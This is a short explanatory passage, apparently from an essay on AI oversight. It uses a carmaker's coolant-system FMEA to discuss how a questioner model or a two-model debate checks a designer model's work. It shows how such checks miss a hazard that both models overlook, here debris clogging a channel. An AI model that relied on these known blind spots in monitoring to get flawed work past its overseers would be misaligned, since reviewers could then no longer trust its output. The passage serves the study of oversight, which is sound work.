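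The first three questions began with statements in the FMEA, so a questioner could find them by going through the rows and asking for evidence. No row would have prompted the fifth question, which was about debris. Without it, the designer model could have answered every other question correctly and the FMEA would still have omitted the clogged channel. A questioner that assumes the coolant is clean, as the designer model did, is unlikely to ask about debris.

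The carmaker could instead have the two models debate whether the FMEA is complete. The questioner would need only one confirmed missing hazard to win. But if it found none, the FMEA could still be incomplete.

More general questions can help. The questioner could work through the HAZOP guide words for each channel, or ask which conditions all the simulations had in common. Software could list those conditions from the log, and the list would include "clean coolant" even if neither model's output mentioned sealant. It would probably also include dozens of harmless conditions, such as the density of the metal, and somebody would still have to notice that coolant in a real car does not stay clean.
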